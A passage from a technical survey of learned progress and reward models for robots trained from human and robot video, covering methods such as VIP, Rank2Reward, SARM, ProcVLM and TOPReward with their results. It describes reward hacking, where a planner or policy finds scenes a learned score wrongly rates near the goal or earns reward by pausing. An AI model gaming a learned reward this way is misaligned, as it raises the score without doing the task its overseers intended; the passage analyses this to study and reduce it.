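With γ = 0.9, every exponent in the second part is 0 on the drawer clip when the distances to the closed drawer are 3.44, 2.71, 1.9, 1 and 0, because each distance is 1 plus 0.9 times the next. If the embedding instead puts the half-closed drawer at a distance of 1, the same as the three-quarters-closed drawer, the exponent for the step between them becomes 1 + 0.9 − 1 = 0.9, and its exponential rises from 1 to 2.46. Moving the half-closed frame away from the goal reduces this error.

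Ordinary time-contrastive training pulls together frames that are close in time. It only makes distant frames further apart than neighbouring ones, so the distance to a far goal can rise and fall along the clip. VIP pulls together the start and goal frames, which are the furthest apart in time, and the step-by-step comparison spreads out the frames between them. The distance to the goal should therefore fall smoothly along the clip.

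Ma and colleagues measured how often the distance to the final frame rose in recordings of a robot completing tasks. With VIP, it rose on 24 per cent of steps. It rose on 32 per cent with R3M, an embedding trained partly with a time-contrastive loss, and on 44 per cent with CLIP, a network that matches pictures with text. VIP was trained only on videos of people, so some of the smoothness carried over to robots. But about a quarter of the steps in these successful runs would still have received a negative reward.

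### When more search makes things worse

The reward in these tests is the reduction in distance, *D*(*o*) − *D*(*o′*). Ma and colleagues point out that this equals a small penalty for the remaining distance plus a potential-based bonus. The bonus doesn't change the best policy, but the penalty is also computed from the embedding, so an error in the embedding can still change which policy is best.

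The simulated tests used FrankaKitchen, where a robot arm has to move common kitchen objects into set positions. Each of the 12 tasks was filmed from three cameras and had a goal image from the end of a successful robot run. Before each action, a planner tried 32 sequences of movements in the simulator and favoured those that ended closest to the goal image.

VIP solved about 30 per cent of the tasks. When the planner could try more sequences, success rose to as much as 44 per cent. R3M and a standard network for recognising objects in photographs often did worse with more search. The planner ran each sequence in the simulator itself, so its predictions were exact and the errors came from the scores. A wider search is more likely to find a picture that the embedding wrongly places near the goal. This is reward hacking, raising a learned score without doing the task it was meant to measure.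 VIP also wrongly places some pictures near the goal, and even at its best it failed in more than half the attempts.

The same reward also reached 40 per cent success in online reinforcement learning. A policy that used VIP to represent the scene but received a reward only for success solved no tasks. A simpler squared-error method of learning the value of the filmed behaviour beat the older embeddings when the gripper started near the object, but did far worse than VIP when the gripper started further away. This suggests that pulling the embeddings of the start and goal images together matters most over longer distances.

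The real robot arm learned to copy recorded actions, without practising the tasks itself. Each action was weighted by exp(τ × reward), where τ sets how much the reward counts. Three tasks had 20 demonstrations each, and the drawer task had 10 demonstrations and 20 failures. The table shows successes out of 10 with the reward weights and with equal weights.

| Task | VIP, weighted | VIP, equal | R3M, weighted | R3M, equal |
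|---|---|---|---|---|
| Close a drawer | 10 | 5 | 8 | 1 |
| Push a bottle to a line | 9 | 5 | 7 | 5 |
| Put a toy melon on a plate | 6 | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| Fold a towel | 9 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

The policy sees the scene through the same embedding in the first two columns, so the rise from 13 to 34 successes in 40 attempts comes from the reward. The weights are higher at moments such as gripping the edge of the towel, which take up few frames but decide whether the attempt works. With an embedding trained in the same way on the robot's demonstrations alone, every attempt failed, mostly because the hardware's safety check stopped the arm. The gap over all four tasks is too wide to be luck, even with only ten attempts per cell.

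### The same footage with a different objective

R3M is a useful comparison with VIP because both trained the same type of network on the same Ego4D footage. Nair, Rajeswaran and colleagues (2022) combined three objectives in *R3M*: frames close in time should have similar embeddings, the embeddings should help a second network judge whether a change in the scene matches a written description of the clip, and most of the numbers in an embedding should be near zero. They intended the embeddings to serve as a robot's visual input when it learns from demonstrations, and tested them that way. With 20 demonstrations per task, a real robot arm in a cluttered apartment succeeded more than half the time at tasks such as putting lettuce in a pan.

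In that role, R3M did about as well as VIP in Ma and colleagues' own test of copying simulated demonstrations, where policies succeeded 56 per cent of the time with R3M and 54 per cent with VIP. On the real arm, R3M was behind even with equal weights, with 6 successes in 40 against VIP's 13. When each embedding's distances also served as the reward, R3M had 15 successes and VIP had 34. An embedding can be a useful input to a policy even if its distances don't measure progress toward the goal well.

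In the HOLD experiments, HOLD-C also gave a better reward than R3M, though it was trained on about 200 hours of video and R3M on 3,500. Both comparisons come from teams proposing a rival to R3M, and R3M's makers had not designed its distances as a reward. Still, both results suggest that more footage, even with written descriptions, does not make up for a training objective that doesn't shape the distance to a goal.

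### Steps that cannot be undone

The distance between two embeddings is the same in both directions. That suits a drawer, which opens about as easily as it closes, but not a change that is hard to reverse. For example, if a video shows someone cracking an egg into a bowl, the whole egg appears only a few steps before the broken one, so training puts the two scenes close together. If the goal image later shows a whole egg in a carton, a broken egg on the table may also seem only a few steps away, and the robot would lose little reward for dropping the egg.

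Ma and colleagues acknowledge the problem but report that it did not affect their results. Their tests were unlikely to reveal it, because a robot can undo most of what it does to doors, knobs, bottles and towels. They suggest replacing the distance with a quasimetric, a type of distance that can differ depending on direction.

HOLD-R can represent this difference, because its network receives the two pictures in order and can give (whole egg, broken egg) a different distance from (broken egg, whole egg). But it trains only on pairs in which the second frame came later, so no clip provides a distance from a broken egg to a whole one, and the network has to extrapolate from other clips. In the experiments, the contrastive version was usually the better reward despite its symmetric distances.

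### Taking the hand out of the picture

All these models learned from images showing human hands and then scored images of grippers. Chang, Prakash and Gupta (2023), in *Look Ma, No Hands! Agent-Environment Factorization of Egocentric Videos*, removed the hands from the images before learning from them. One network finds the hand in each frame, and a second fills in the background behind it. The second is a diffusion model, which generates images by removing noise in stages. When the hand hides a detail, this network can copy it from three earlier frames. It learned by filling in hand-shaped holes, and training counted errors only where the original image had no hand, so the correct background was known.

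Erasing the hand also removes useful information, because a hand approaching a handle is a sign of progress. Chang and colleagues therefore put a green dot at the highest point of the erased hand. They mark an erased gripper the same way.

The test of the effect on rewards used models trained to predict progress from 0 to 1 on about 1,000 kitchen clips of people opening drawers, cupboards and fridges. The models then ordered frames from 25 recordings of a hand-held grabber doing the same tasks.

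| Training images | Spearman correlation |
|---|---|
| Original frames | 0.558 |
| Hand removed | 0.605 |
| Hand removed, dot added | 0.614 |

Removing the hand accounts for most of the improvement. The dot adds only 0.009, which is too small a difference to conclude much from on 25 recordings. But when a real robot learned to open a drawer, the version with the dot succeeded more often than the other two. That robot only had to learn how far to reach before closing its gripper, so the gripper's position was most of what it needed to know. In a task like HOLD's puck pushing, the arm's position misled the policy, and a dot would restore some of that misleading information.

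The method takes 13.6 seconds per image, which is too slow to reward a robot as it moves. It also corrects only the difference in appearance. Even with the hand removed, the estimated temporal distance between a thin book lying flat on a table and the same book in the air is still short.

### Checking for unfamiliar scenes

A wrongly high reward does harm only once a robot finds it, but training takes robots to places that no demonstration visited. *Rank2Reward* (Yang, Tjia and colleagues, 2024) handles this by combining a progress score with a check on whether the scene resembles the demonstrations.

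The progress score uses only the order of frames. The model gives each frame a number *u*, and the probability that frame *i* comes later than frame *j* is

exp(*u*ᵢ)/(exp(*u*ᵢ) + exp(*u*ⱼ))

Training raises this probability for frames that did come later. The model doesn't predict how many steps separate two frames, so a person's uneven pace matters less. If *u* = 0 at the start of the task, the probability that scene *s* is further along than the start is *p*(*s*) = 1/(1 + exp(−*u*(*s*))).

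For the check, a classifier learns to tell frames of the demonstrations from frames of the robot's own attempts. If *C*(*s*) is its probability that a scene came from a demonstration, the reward is

log *p*(*s*) + α[log *C*(*s*) − log(1 − *C*(*s*))]

where α sets the weight of the check. Suppose α = 1 and an unfamiliar scene has *u* = 3 and *C* = 0.1. It earns −0.05 for apparent progress and −2.20 for being unfamiliar. A scene halfway through the task with *u* = 1 and *C* = 0.5 earns −0.31 and no penalty, so the robot does better to stay on the known route.

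Yang and colleagues show the effect in a maze with two walls. After 20 demonstrations, the ranking model gave high scores to areas that no demonstration had entered, and moving towards higher scores didn't always lead to the goal. Those areas no longer had high scores once the classifier had learned from the robot's attempts.

A real arm learned six tasks with the combined reward, each in under two hours. With the classifier but not the ranking, it failed to learn three of them (pushing around an obstacle, opening a drawer and drawing) and left 60 per cent of the objects on the table in a sweeping task. So the classifier alone is not enough to guide a robot that starts far from the goal.

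This remedy is hard to combine with videos of people. A classifier that compares human demonstrations with robot attempts can separate them perfectly by detecting a hand, and would then penalise everything the robot does. Yang and colleagues list the difference between filmed people and robots as unsolved, along with the classifier's sensitivity to background changes. They trained a version on 20,000 Ego4D clips, but no robot learned from it. On four new clips, its score rose as the video approached the right goal image and stayed lower for a wrong one. The remedy also discourages routes absent from the demonstrations, even better ones.

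### Lowering the robot's own scores

In 2025, Ayalew, Zhang and colleagues, in *PROGRESSOR*, built the correction into the progress model itself. Their model looks at three pictures, the start, the present and the goal. If these are frames *i*, *j* and *g* of a clip, the correct answer is

(*j* − *i*)/(*g* − *i*)

In a stretch of video from frame 10 to frame 50, frame 30 has a progress of 0.5. Because the start and the goal have different roles, the model can treat a task and its reverse differently. The model outputs a best estimate of progress and a range of likely values, and the reward is the best estimate minus a penalty for uncertainty.

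During practice, the model keeps training on the demonstrations and also trains on the robot's attempts, without a separate classifier. For the attempts, the target is 0.9 times the model's current estimate. If the robot finds a scene that wrongly scores 0.8, training lowers the score towards 0.72, then towards 0.65, and so on. Scenes that also appear in the demonstrations keep their scores because training on the demonstrations raises them again.

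Across six simulated tasks, this correction helped most with opening a door and hammering. It hurt performance in a simple reaching task, where the robot did well early on and then got worse. The correction applies the same factor of 0.9 to false peaks and real successes, and Ayalew and colleagues suspect that it kept lowering the scores of attempts that already looked like the demonstrations.

The demonstrations in those tests came from simulated robots. For tests on a real arm, the team trained the model on about 1.3 million frames of people in kitchens and then kept it fixed, without the online correction. The arm learned by weighted copying, as in VIP's tests, from 20 successful and 20 failed attempts at each of four tasks. PROGRESSOR gave the best average success. Its advantage was clearest in opening a drawer and pushing a block, where VIP and R3M, trained on the same kitchen footage,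 did noticeably worse. In the failed pushing attempts, the robot stopped halfway, and PROGRESSOR's scores separated these attempts from the successes more clearly than the other methods' scores did.

The real-robot result supports learning progress from human video, and the simulated result supports correcting the score online. Neither shows that the correction works on robot attempts when the model was trained on human video, the case in which false peaks should be most common.

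### Distances for finding the way

Video filmed while moving through a building looks much the same whether a person or a robot carries the camera, so navigation avoids most of the problem with hands. *VLD* (Milikic, Patel and Frey, 2025) trained a distance model for navigation on about 3,000 hours of video from simulated walks through scanned buildings, YouTube walking videos, Ego4D and real robots. The model predicts the number of steps between the current view and a goal image. It also outputs its confidence, which lets training tolerate large errors when the two views have nothing in common.

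The table gives Kendall's rank correlation between the predicted and true order of frames. The indoor column uses simulated walks in buildings that were not in the training data, starting up to 20 steps from the goal. The outdoor column uses walking videos, starting up to 50 steps away.

| Model | Indoor, simulated | Real walking videos |
|---|---|---|
| VIP | 0.29 | 0.28 |
| VIP, retrained for navigation | 0.55 | 0.32 |
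| VLD, simulated walks only | 0.81 | 0.44 |
| VLD, real video only | 0.10 | 0.23 |
| VLD, all sources | 0.82 | 0.69 |

A model trained only on real video predicted almost the same distance for every pair of views. Milikic and colleagues think this is because people in walking videos often have no particular destination, whereas the simulated walker always took the shortest path to an object. Adding real video to the simulated walks raised the correlation on real scenes from 0.44 to 0.69. The assumption that people take roughly the shortest route seems to hold well enough for clips of someone closing a drawer, but not for a stroll through a city.

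The robot's policy never trains on VLD's predictions. It learns in a simulator, where the reward is based on the true distance, so it can't learn to exploit errors in the learned distance. The policy also receives the distance as an input. During training, the team distorts this input with a small model of VLD's typical errors, which are larger when the goal is out of view, so that the policy doesn't learn to rely on a perfect distance. After training, VLD's predictions replace the distorted distance without further learning.

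Policies trained this way reached the goal in 58.7 per cent of trials in one set of simulated buildings and 76.2 per cent in another. Success fell to 4.9 and 11.5 per cent when generic noise replaced VLD's pattern of mistakes. On a physical robot, the VLD policy succeeded in 88 per cent of trials, compared with 60 per cent for a policy trained directly from images, even though the latter had done better in simulation.

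## Dividing long tasks into steps and rewarding each, from 2023

If progress is defined as the share of a video clip that has passed, the same step can get different labels in different clips. For example, one person folds a shirt in a 20-second clip and finishes the first fold after 6 seconds. Another stands over the shirt for 20 seconds, then folds at the same speed, finishing the first fold 26 seconds into a 40-second clip. The same fold is labelled 0.3 in the first clip and 0.65 in the second. A network that minimises squared error would predict about 0.48 for both from a single frame. If it also receives the preceding frames, it can learn that progress rises to 0.5 while someone stands still, and a robot rewarded for rising progress could then earn reward by waiting.

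Long tasks leave more room for pauses, retries and detours than short ones such as closing a drawer. Work on perceptual rewards in 2016 had already split short clips into two or three stages. From 2023, researchers applied the idea to tasks that last minutes and measured progress within each step.

### Models that count frames

*Am I Done?* (Becattini, Uricchio and colleagues, 2017) introduced progress prediction as a computer vision task and labelled each frame with the share of the action's running time that had passed. Its network, ProgressNet, processes the video up to the current frame and keeps a memory of earlier frames. On short clips of 21 kinds of action, its mean squared error was 0.026, compared with 0.084 for always predicting 0.5. On 24 kinds of activity from the UCF-101 video collection, such as diving and walking a dog, the errors were 0.049 and 0.083.

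Two of the reported failures are partly due to the label or the image, as well as the network. In one clip, a golfer hesitates before the swing, and the network's progress estimate falls behind the label. The label keeps rising while the golfer does nothing, so the lower estimate is arguably better. In another clip, a floor routine starts and ends in almost the same pose, and the estimate reaches completion within a few frames.

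Becattini and colleagues also checked whether ProgressNet was only timing the action. They compared it with a clock that divides the frame number by the average length of that kind of action. The clock's error on UCF-101 was 0.112, worse than predicting 0.5 every time. De Boer, van Gemert and colleagues (2023) built a better clock in *Is there progress in activity progress prediction?* For each frame number, it predicts the average progress of the training videos at that frame. If those videos last 100, 200 and 400 frames, it predicts 0.29 at frame 50, the average of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125. At frame 150 the shortest video has ended, so it predicts 0.56, the average for the other two.

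They compared this frame counter with five networks, including ProgressNet. They also replaced every frame with random noise, so the networks could learn only from the number of frames so far. On UCF-101 and on Breakfast, which shows 10 cooking activities in 18 kitchens, at least four of the five networks did at least as well with noise as with the real video. The paper is inconsistent about whether ProgressNet beat frame counting on UCF-101 when it received whole videos. When the networks trained on random stretches of UCF-101 at random speeds, which makes counting useless, all five did about as well as always answering 50 per cent.

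The same networks could estimate progress from images that showed it clearly. On synthetic videos of a progress bar filling up, all five beat frame counting, which had an average error of 12.9 percentage points. On videos of gallbladder operations, two of the five did slightly better than frame counting. In two example operations, the estimates shifted when the first instrument appeared and again when the collection bag came into view near the end.

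De Boer and colleagues conclude that progress prediction needs recognisable turning points that always fall at about the same percentage. All five networks use designs from 2019 or earlier, so the result is weak evidence of how well a current model could do. But the weakness in the test remained in Liang and colleagues' 2026 comparison, where the clock still beat 27 newer evaluators on frame order.

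### Where the steps come from

Surgery has turning points because surgeons follow fixed phases. Other tasks need another way to identify where one step ends and the next begins, and in instructional videos the easiest clue to obtain is the narration. HowTo100M is a very large collection of narrated how-to videos. Automatic transcripts show roughly when the speaker mentions each action, and a model can learn to match those words with the pictures on screen at the time. But the words and pictures may not match, because a cook may mention the eggs while still sifting flour or talk about something unrelated while kneading dough.

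CrossTask supplies an ordered list of steps for each of its main tasks, so a model only has to find when each step happens. The order narrows the search. If whisking is listed after adding eggs, it can't start before the eggs go in. In COIN, annotators marked the start and end of each step, so a model can learn the boundaries directly. Ego-Exo4D has step labels for activities that a wearer's camera and outside cameras recorded at the same time, so a model can learn what a step looks like from both viewpoints.

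A model can find the steps of a task without words or labels by comparing many videos of it and grouping similar frames. UTE, one of the networks that de Boer and colleagues tested, learns to predict progress and then uses the resulting embeddings to discover classes of action. This works best if each step falls at about the same point in every video, so elapsed time still helps determine what counts as a step.

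Step boundaries were still hard to place in 2026, even in robot recordings, which lack the cuts and close-ups of instructional video. Feng, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *ProcVLM*, asked several vision-language models to divide such recordings into steps. GPT-5.4 had an F1 score of 0.52 and Gemini 3.1 Pro 0.47, where 1 is perfect. ProcVLM, a much smaller model they trained for the task, scored 0.69 on recordings from its training datasets and 0.58 on simulated tasks it had not seen.

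### A separate reward for each step

*One-Shot Learning of Multi-Step Tasks from Observation via Activity Localization in Auxiliary Video* (Goo and Niekum, 2019) describes an early system that rewards individual steps. A user demonstrates the task once and marks the steps. The system then searches other, unmarked videos for examples of each step and learns a reward from them. Clips of people opening different boxes, for example, can show whether the colour of the box matters, which a single clip can't.

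*AVID* (2019) deals with the difference in appearance between a person and a robot by translating video of the person into video of the robot. It uses CycleGAN, a pair of networks that translate images between two collections. The networks do not need matched pairs of images, because they are trained so that an image translated into the other style and back matches the original. A success classifier for each stage of the task then learns from translated images of how that stage should look at its end with a robot arm.

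The robot practises one stage at a time. If an attempt fails, it learns to return to the end of the previous stage and try again, and a person gives feedback on whether it has finished. The tasks were making coffee with a machine and retrieving a cup. The reward for a stage depends only on reaching its end, so the demonstrator's speed doesn't affect it. However, a plain success classifier is as uninformative within a stage as it is over a whole task. The translation also changes only the person's appearance, so the arm may still be unable to make a movement that needs fingers.

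### Where the distance stops falling

*Universal Visual Decomposer* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2023) divides videos of long tasks into steps without labels or extra training. The method, UVD, uses existing embeddings such as VIP, in which the distance to a goal image falls fairly steadily during a short clip of one action. The distance doesn't fall steadily in a long video, because opening a microwave, for example, doesn't make the kitchen look any more like a goal image of an open sliding cabinet.

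UVD works backwards from the last frame of a video, which it takes as the final goal. Suppose the embedding distances from eight frames to the last one are 7, 6, 4, 5, 6, 4, 2 and 0. Going back from the end, the distance grows from 0 to 2, 4 and 6, as expected if those frames all move towards the same goal. At frame 4 it drops to 5, so UVD takes that frame as the end of an earlier step, measures distances to it instead, and continues back to the start. UVD smooths the distances first and sets a minimum gap between subgoals, since otherwise small fluctuations in the embedding would create new steps.

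As in VIP's tests, the robot is rewarded for reducing a distance, but UVD measures that distance to the current subgoal. Once the distance is small enough, UVD switches to the next subgoal. Zhang and colleagues tested this on a simulated arm that had to open a microwave, move a kettle, flip a light switch and slide a cabinet, guided only by one video. When the final frame was the only goal, no run completed the sequence with either the VIP or the R3M embedding. With UVD's subgoals, the success rate averaged 65 per cent over three runs and reached 100 per cent in the best. Both conditions used the same embeddings, so the division into steps accounts for the difference.

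They also trained policies to copy recorded actions, giving them the next subgoal as input instead of the final frame. Each recording covered four of seven kitchen objects, and the recordings included 24 different orders. On the 16 orders used in training, subgoals made almost no difference with VIP (73.7 per cent success against 73.6). On the other eight, subgoals raised success from 3.5 to 18.8 per cent. Zhang and colleagues argue that embeddings trained to show steady progress benefit most. That holds for the number of steps completed. In full successes, however, LIV, which was designed to show steady progress, gained slightly less than CLIP, which learned from still pictures.

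### A stage, then progress within it

UVD's subgoals have no names, and two videos of the same task can produce different numbers of them, so they provide no common scale. *SARM* (Chen, Yu and colleagues, 2026; first released in 2025) starts from a written list of steps. Annotators mark where each step begins and ends in recordings of a remotely controlled robot folding T-shirts. The researchers had found that labeling progress by elapsed time could give a fully flattened shirt any value from 0.2 to 0.8.

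Let ᾱₖ be the average share of a recording that step *k* takes up, over the whole dataset. If P_{k−1} is the sum of these shares for all earlier steps, and τ runs from 0 to 1 over the current step, the label is

*y* = P_{k−1} + ᾱₖτ

The first fold is complete 30 per cent of the way through one shirt clip and 65 per cent of the way through the other. The average is 47.5 per cent, so the completed fold now has a label of 0.475 in both clips. SARM learns these labels with two networks. The first predicts the stage, and the second uses that prediction to estimate τ. It also trains on clips in which some frames run backwards, so that the estimate can fall.

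To test SARM, Chen and colleagues used each model's scores to sort 36 new robot runs into successes, partial successes and failures. SARM's scores placed 35 runs in the right group. ReWiND, which labels progress by frame number and also trains on reversed frames, placed 27 correctly, and SARM trained without reversed frames placed 30. On a second task, unloading dishes from a rack, SARM placed 30 correctly and ReWiND 28. The gap may be smaller because time is a less misleading label for unloading a dish, which takes only a few movements, than for flattening a shirt, which can take many attempts.

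The team then used the scores to choose which parts of 200 hours of mixed-quality folding demonstrations a robot should copy. They gave full weight to stretches where SARM's estimate rose by more than a threshold, none to stretches where it fell, and partial weight to those in between. The table shows successes in 12 trials after the longer of two training runs.

| Training data | Fold a flattened shirt | Fold a crumpled shirt |
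|---|---|---|
| All demonstrations, equal weight | 1 | 0 |
| Only demonstrations under 2 minutes | 7 | 0 |
| All, weighted by ReWiND | 6 | 3 |
| All, weighted by SARM | 10 | 8 |

Selecting demonstrations only by speed helped with the flattened shirt but not the crumpled one. The gap between eight successes and none is too large to put down to luck, but eight against three is less certain with so few trials. The shirt robot never practised with SARM's score as a reward, so the table shows that SARM can sort good footage from bad, but not that its score would stay reliable if a robot learned to exploit its errors. Chen and colleagues did use SARM as a reward for practice, but only on a simulated pick-and-place task.

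### How much a step is worth

SARM needs a new list of steps and new annotations for every task. Feng and colleagues had large vision-language models write both. For each recording, a model views the whole video, infers a plan, and marks when each step happens. This gave them labels for about 400,000 recordings (60 million frames) from 30 real and simulated robot datasets. Their model, ProcVLM, learns to write out the remaining steps before it estimates progress.

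The progress label assigns each step a share of the total progress. In a recording with *K* steps, each step gets a weight of *K* times its share of the running time, but never less than 0.75 or more than 1.25. The step's share of the total progress is its weight divided by the sum of all the weights. Within the step, the label rises in proportion to how much the picture changes from frame to frame, so a pause adds almost nothing. The table shows the three kinds of label for the two shirt clips, with the first fold as one step and the rest of the folding as another.

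| Moment | Elapsed time | SARM's labels | ProcVLM's labels |
|---|---|---|---|
| Steady folder completes the first fold | 0.30 | 0.475 | 0.375 |
| Other folder stops waiting | 0.50 | 0.365 | about 0 |
| Other folder completes the first fold | 0.65 | 0.475 | 0.625 |

SARM gives the fold the same label for both people but still gives the second person 0.365 for standing there, because the label rises evenly with time within each step. ProcVLM's labels don't rise during the wait, but the wait makes the first step longer, which raises its weight, so the same fold still gets two different labels. Visual change is also an imperfect measure of work. When a gripper misses a cup three times, the picture changes a good deal, and the label rises with each miss.

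The quality of the automatic annotations is also a concern. Feng and colleagues relied partly on models from the Qwen3-VL family to annotate, and the large Qwen3-VL scored only 0.39 on boundaries when they tested it directly. The annotation procedure gives the models more structure than a single question does, and the team refined ProcVLM on about 15,000 recordings whose boundaries people had checked against the video. They still list errors in the steps and boundaries as a limitation.

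On a set of real robot successes and failures, ProcVLM at first ordered the frames of successful runs poorly, with a correlation of 0.49. After training on one successful example per task, it reached 0.91 and got better at telling success from failure. A version without the large-scale training reached 0.83, and an untrained model did worse with the written reasoning than without it. So most of the benefit seems to come from the step labels in pretraining, and little from having the model write out the steps when it answers.

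Feng and colleagues also trained policies with these scores. In a simulator, policies trained with ProcVLM did about as well at putting a container on a plate as those trained with Robometer, a reward model trained partly on comparisons between runs, and did better at moving a can next to a pot. On a real robot arm stacking bowls, weighting 50 demonstrations by ProcVLM's estimates raised the policy's score, which includes partial credit, from 70.8 to 83.3 per cent. The gain was larger earlier in training, when the unweighted policy seemed to be copying the demonstrators' repeated grasps.

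### Labels that fall after a mistake

In SARM's training data, progress goes down only when the frames are played backwards, and the team excluded recordings with serious mistakes. But reversed footage of a bottle being placed doesn't look like a bottle being dropped. *Tracking Task Progress Through Errors and Recovery* (Wang, Niu and colleagues, 2026) introduced ReSTEP, a dataset of 3,156 episodes in which a robot either turns parcels label-up and pushes them onwards, or scans medicine bottles and puts them in a basket. Annotators marked the stages and the frames in which something goes wrong, such as an empty grasp. Of the episodes, 263 contain a mistake, and all of them end in success.

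During a marked mistake, the progress label falls at the rate at which it had been rising, but not below zero. Suppose a stage runs from 0 to 0.5 over 100 frames, or 0.005 per frame. A mistake that starts at 0.3 and lasts 20 frames lowers the label to 0.2. The label then climbs by 0.015 per frame to reach 0.5 in the stage's remaining 20 frames. The size of the fall depends on how long the mistake lasts, not on how much work it undoes, so an empty grasp lowers the label as much as a dropped bottle if both take a second.

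Wang and colleagues' model, REMORA, assigns a probability to each of 201 levels of progress, which helps when different stages look alike. If the camera shows a gripper holding a bottle, the robot may have just picked it up, at a progress of 0.2, or be about to put it down, at 0.7. Averaging the two gives 0.45, which is wrong in both cases. REMORA instead picks the peak in its distribution nearest to its previous estimate. It also carries a small visual memory from frame to frame.

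On the bottle task, REMORA's average error was 3.3 percentage points, compared with 3.5 for SARM trained on the same labels. When Wang and colleagues took the middle of the distribution instead of the nearest peak, REMORA's error rose to 6.0. On parcels, REMORA's error was 1.1 points and SARM's was 1.8. The nearest-peak rule made no real difference on that task, where only one of the 196 test episodes contained a mistake. REMORA's estimates were much smoother on both tasks, but SARM put the bottle frames in a slightly better order, with a rank correlation of 0.978 against 0.959. No robot has yet learned from REMORA's scores.

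Wang and colleagues measured this correlation against their error-aware labels, because measuring it against elapsed time would have penalised a model for correctly lowering its progress estimate after a mistake.

### Orders, options and repetitions

A fixed list of steps can cause problems when people can do a task in more than one order. For example, a shirt task might have four stages worth 0.1, 0.4, 0.4 and 0.1, the last of which is placing the folded shirt in a corner. SARM's formula gives any frame in that stage at least 0.9 because it counts the earlier stages as complete. If a robot carried an unfolded shirt to the corner and the stage network misclassified this as the last stage, the robot would get credit for folding it had skipped. UVD has a related problem because each subgoal is a picture of the whole scene. If the demonstrator opened the microwave before moving the kettle, a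 robot that moves the kettle first won't match the first picture. ProcVLM calculates its labels separately for each recording, which allows any order but loses the common scale that SARM's averages provide.

Optional steps are easier to handle when the starting scene shows that they are unnecessary. In ReSTEP, a parcel that already lies label-up needs no flip, so the episode starts with credit for that stage. Zhang and colleagues tested UVD on a real arm with one step already done, for example with the fries already on the plate. Policies with subgoals succeeded in 15 to 25 per cent of trials on three tasks, while policies that received only the final image never succeeded. Other optional steps depend on the person. Some people iron a shirt before folding it and others don't, and a picture of a crumpled shirt doesn't show whether ironing is part of the task.

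Repeated steps are hard to track because an image may not show how many have already been done. Adding a second spoonful of sugar looks like adding the first. In their 2026 survey of progress models, Zhang and colleagues describe progress as a hidden state that depends on history, and Wang and colleagues' parcel results support this. The average error was 1.5 points with four frames spread over the last tenth of a second, 1.14 with four frames spread over three seconds, and 1.10 with REMORA's running memory. Three seconds of history gave nearly all of the benefit there, but a model would need a much longer memory if someone answered the phone between two spoonfuls.

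Few of these methods learned their steps from videos of people, even though instructional video is plentiful. AVID learned its stages from human clips. UVD uses embeddings learned from human video, but in the robot tests it divided recordings of robots. SARM, ProcVLM and REMORA learned their steps from robot recordings alone. SARM and REMORA also take the robot's joint positions as input, which videos of people don't contain. ProcVLM needs only images and an instruction, so it could in principle train on human video. Feng and colleagues mention another model, R²VLM, that estimates progress on Ego4D's first-person footage.

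Narrated videos would also bring back the problem of speech that doesn't match the action. If a cook mentions the eggs ten seconds early, a system that takes its step boundaries from the narration will mark the egg step as started while she is still sifting flour. A robot rewarded for reaching that step could then earn the reward without taking the eggs out of their box.

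## Vision-language models as judges of progress, from 2022

SARM requires a list of steps for each task, which takes less work than writing a reward by hand. A single sentence describing the task takes even less work, and it can also replace a goal image. But to score a scene against a sentence, a model has to connect the words with the camera images.

In 2022, researchers began using CLIP, a network that matches images with text, to compute rewards. The simplest method, as Zhang and colleagues describe it in their survey, computes one embedding for the camera image and another for the instruction, and uses their similarity as the reward. This needs no robot data. But CLIP learned from single images, and an image of a hand on a half-open drawer fits "open the drawer" and "close the drawer" equally well.

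*LIV* (Ma, Kumar and colleagues, 2023) trains on video instead. It keeps VIP's loss, which shapes the distance to a goal image, and adds a second loss that pulls the last frame of each clip towards the clip's written description and away from other descriptions. This places the description close to the finished scene, so the distance to the description can replace the distance to a goal image. The training clips were all human videos from EPIC-KITCHENS, in which people film their own cooking. LIV could score videos of robots absent from its training, and it beat earlier rewards and visual representations in several simulated and real environments.

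*RoboCLIP* (Sontakke, Zhang and colleagues, 2023) skips reward training by using a network already trained to match clips with text on the narrated how-to videos of HowTo100M. At the end of each attempt, the robot receives one reward, the similarity between the video of the attempt and either a sentence or a single demonstration video, which can show a person. Policies trained this way performed two to three times as well as competing imitation methods. However, a single reward at the end doesn't identify which of the robot's movements helped.

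*Video-Language Critic* (Alakuijala, McLean and colleagues, 2024) switched to training on robot videos. One loss matches clips with their captions, and another makes the score rise over the course of a successful clip. After training on Open X-Embodiment, a collection of robot recordings from many laboratories, the model provided a reward that let simulated arms learn about twice as efficiently as they did with a success reward alone.

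### Asking a general model

A large vision-language model can also answer questions, so a researcher can ask it how much of a task is complete. But if it receives the frames in order, it can return rising percentages without using the pictures. *Vision Language Models are In-Context Value Learners* (Ma, Hejna and colleagues, 2024) presents GVL, which shuffles the frames to prevent this. The model receives the instruction and the first frame, marked as 0 per cent, and estimates a percentage for each of the other frames. For the drawer clip, it might receive frames 4, 2, 5 and 3, and the right answers would be 75, 25, 100 and 50. Software then puts the answers back in order.

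The prompt can also include a worked example, such as frames from another video with their percentages filled in. In GVL, the example can be a clip of a person even when the task is for a robot. One clip is enough, and the model doesn't need retraining. The example's percentages still come from elapsed time, so they keep rising during pauses.

GVL works much better with some models than with others. Chen, Harrison and colleagues (2026), in *TOPReward*, suspected that the weaker ones understand the videos but are bad at writing numbers. Their method avoids numbers. It states that the video shows a robot completing the instruction, asks whether this is true, and reads the probability that the model's next word is "True". The reward at step *t* is

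*r*ₜ = log *p*("True" | video up to *t*, instruction)

If the probability rises from 0.02 to 0.2 as the drawer closes, the reward rises from −3.9 to −1.6. Chen and colleagues also tried the probability of the whole instruction, which worked less well. They think this is because the model assigns higher probability to the names of objects in view. An apple on the table raises the probability of "peel the apple" even if nobody is peeling it.

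The table gives Spearman's rank correlation between the scores and the order of the frames in successful robot recordings. The second column of results uses the team's own benchmark. The last row shows the model from *ROBOMETER* (Liang, Korkmaz and colleagues, 2026), which was trained on about a million recordings.

| Method | Underlying model | Open X-Embodiment | ManiRewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
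| GVL | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.22 | 0.32 |
| GVL | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.57 | Not reported |
| TOPReward | Qwen3-VL-8B | 0.87 | 0.94 |
| TOPReward | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.43 | Not reported |
| Robometer | Qwen3-VL-4B, trained further | 0.84 | 0.86 |

With the open Qwen model, reading a probability works far better than asking for a percentage. Asking for a percentage works better with Gemini, perhaps because its interface requires a chat format, which also lowered the scores of open models. TOPReward uses no reward training, so its accuracy comes from the general pretraining of the models it uses.

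### What a high rank correlation leaves out

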